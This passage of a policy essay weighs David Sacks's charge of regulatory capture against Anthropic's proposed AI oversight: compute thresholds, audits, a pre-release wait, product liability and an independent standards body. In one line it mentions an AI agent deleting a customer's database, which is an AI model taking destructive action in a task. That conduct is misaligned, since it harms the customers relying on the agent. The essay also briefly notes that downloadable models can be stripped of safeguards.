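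David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that dominant companies shape their industry's regulation to suit themselves. Sacks argues that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", while businesses adapting small models for their own use can't. A $2 million audit would be trivial to Anthropic but could consume a startup's entire budget. In October, Sacks had made a similar complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and Sacks warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports.

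Sacks is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, and 10²⁵ is a tenth of the level in California's law. But this is mainly an objection to where the threshold is set. Legislators could set it higher, raise it over time, or exempt companies below a certain revenue. Anthropic says in its own policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Exemptions also carry a risk, because safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. How many companies a law should cover depends on how dangerous those small models are, and Amodei and Sacks could settle more of their dispute by arguing about that than about motives.

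The charge of capture also fits audits and embedded evaluators better than it fits a 60- to 90-day wait. Audits and embedded evaluators have fixed costs, which favour large companies. A wait would most hurt whichever lab is ahead and would hardly affect a startup that builds on other companies' models. Anthropic might still gain if the wait slowed OpenAI more than it slowed Anthropic, but a wait would be an odd choice if the aim were to keep small competitors out.

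*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes a company pay for the harm its product causes, instead of an approval regime. Liability could work well when an agent deletes a customer's database, because the loss is clear and a court can put a price on it. It also spares careful startups the cost of an audit. It works less well for a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it is worth, and for a stolen model, because victims may never learn whose safeguards failed.

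One can share Sacks's suspicion and still want regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Gallagher points to accounting as a model. In the United States, an independent board of specialists, overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting standards, so companies don't write the rules their auditors apply. An equivalent body for AI would partly answer the charge of regulatory capture, but it would need experts, many of whom work for the labs.

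By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for oversight, Congress had passed nothing. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) notes that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Advocates of a strict federal law will therefore probably have to accept a narrower one or work through the states, where legislators can add to the three laws that already require frameworks.
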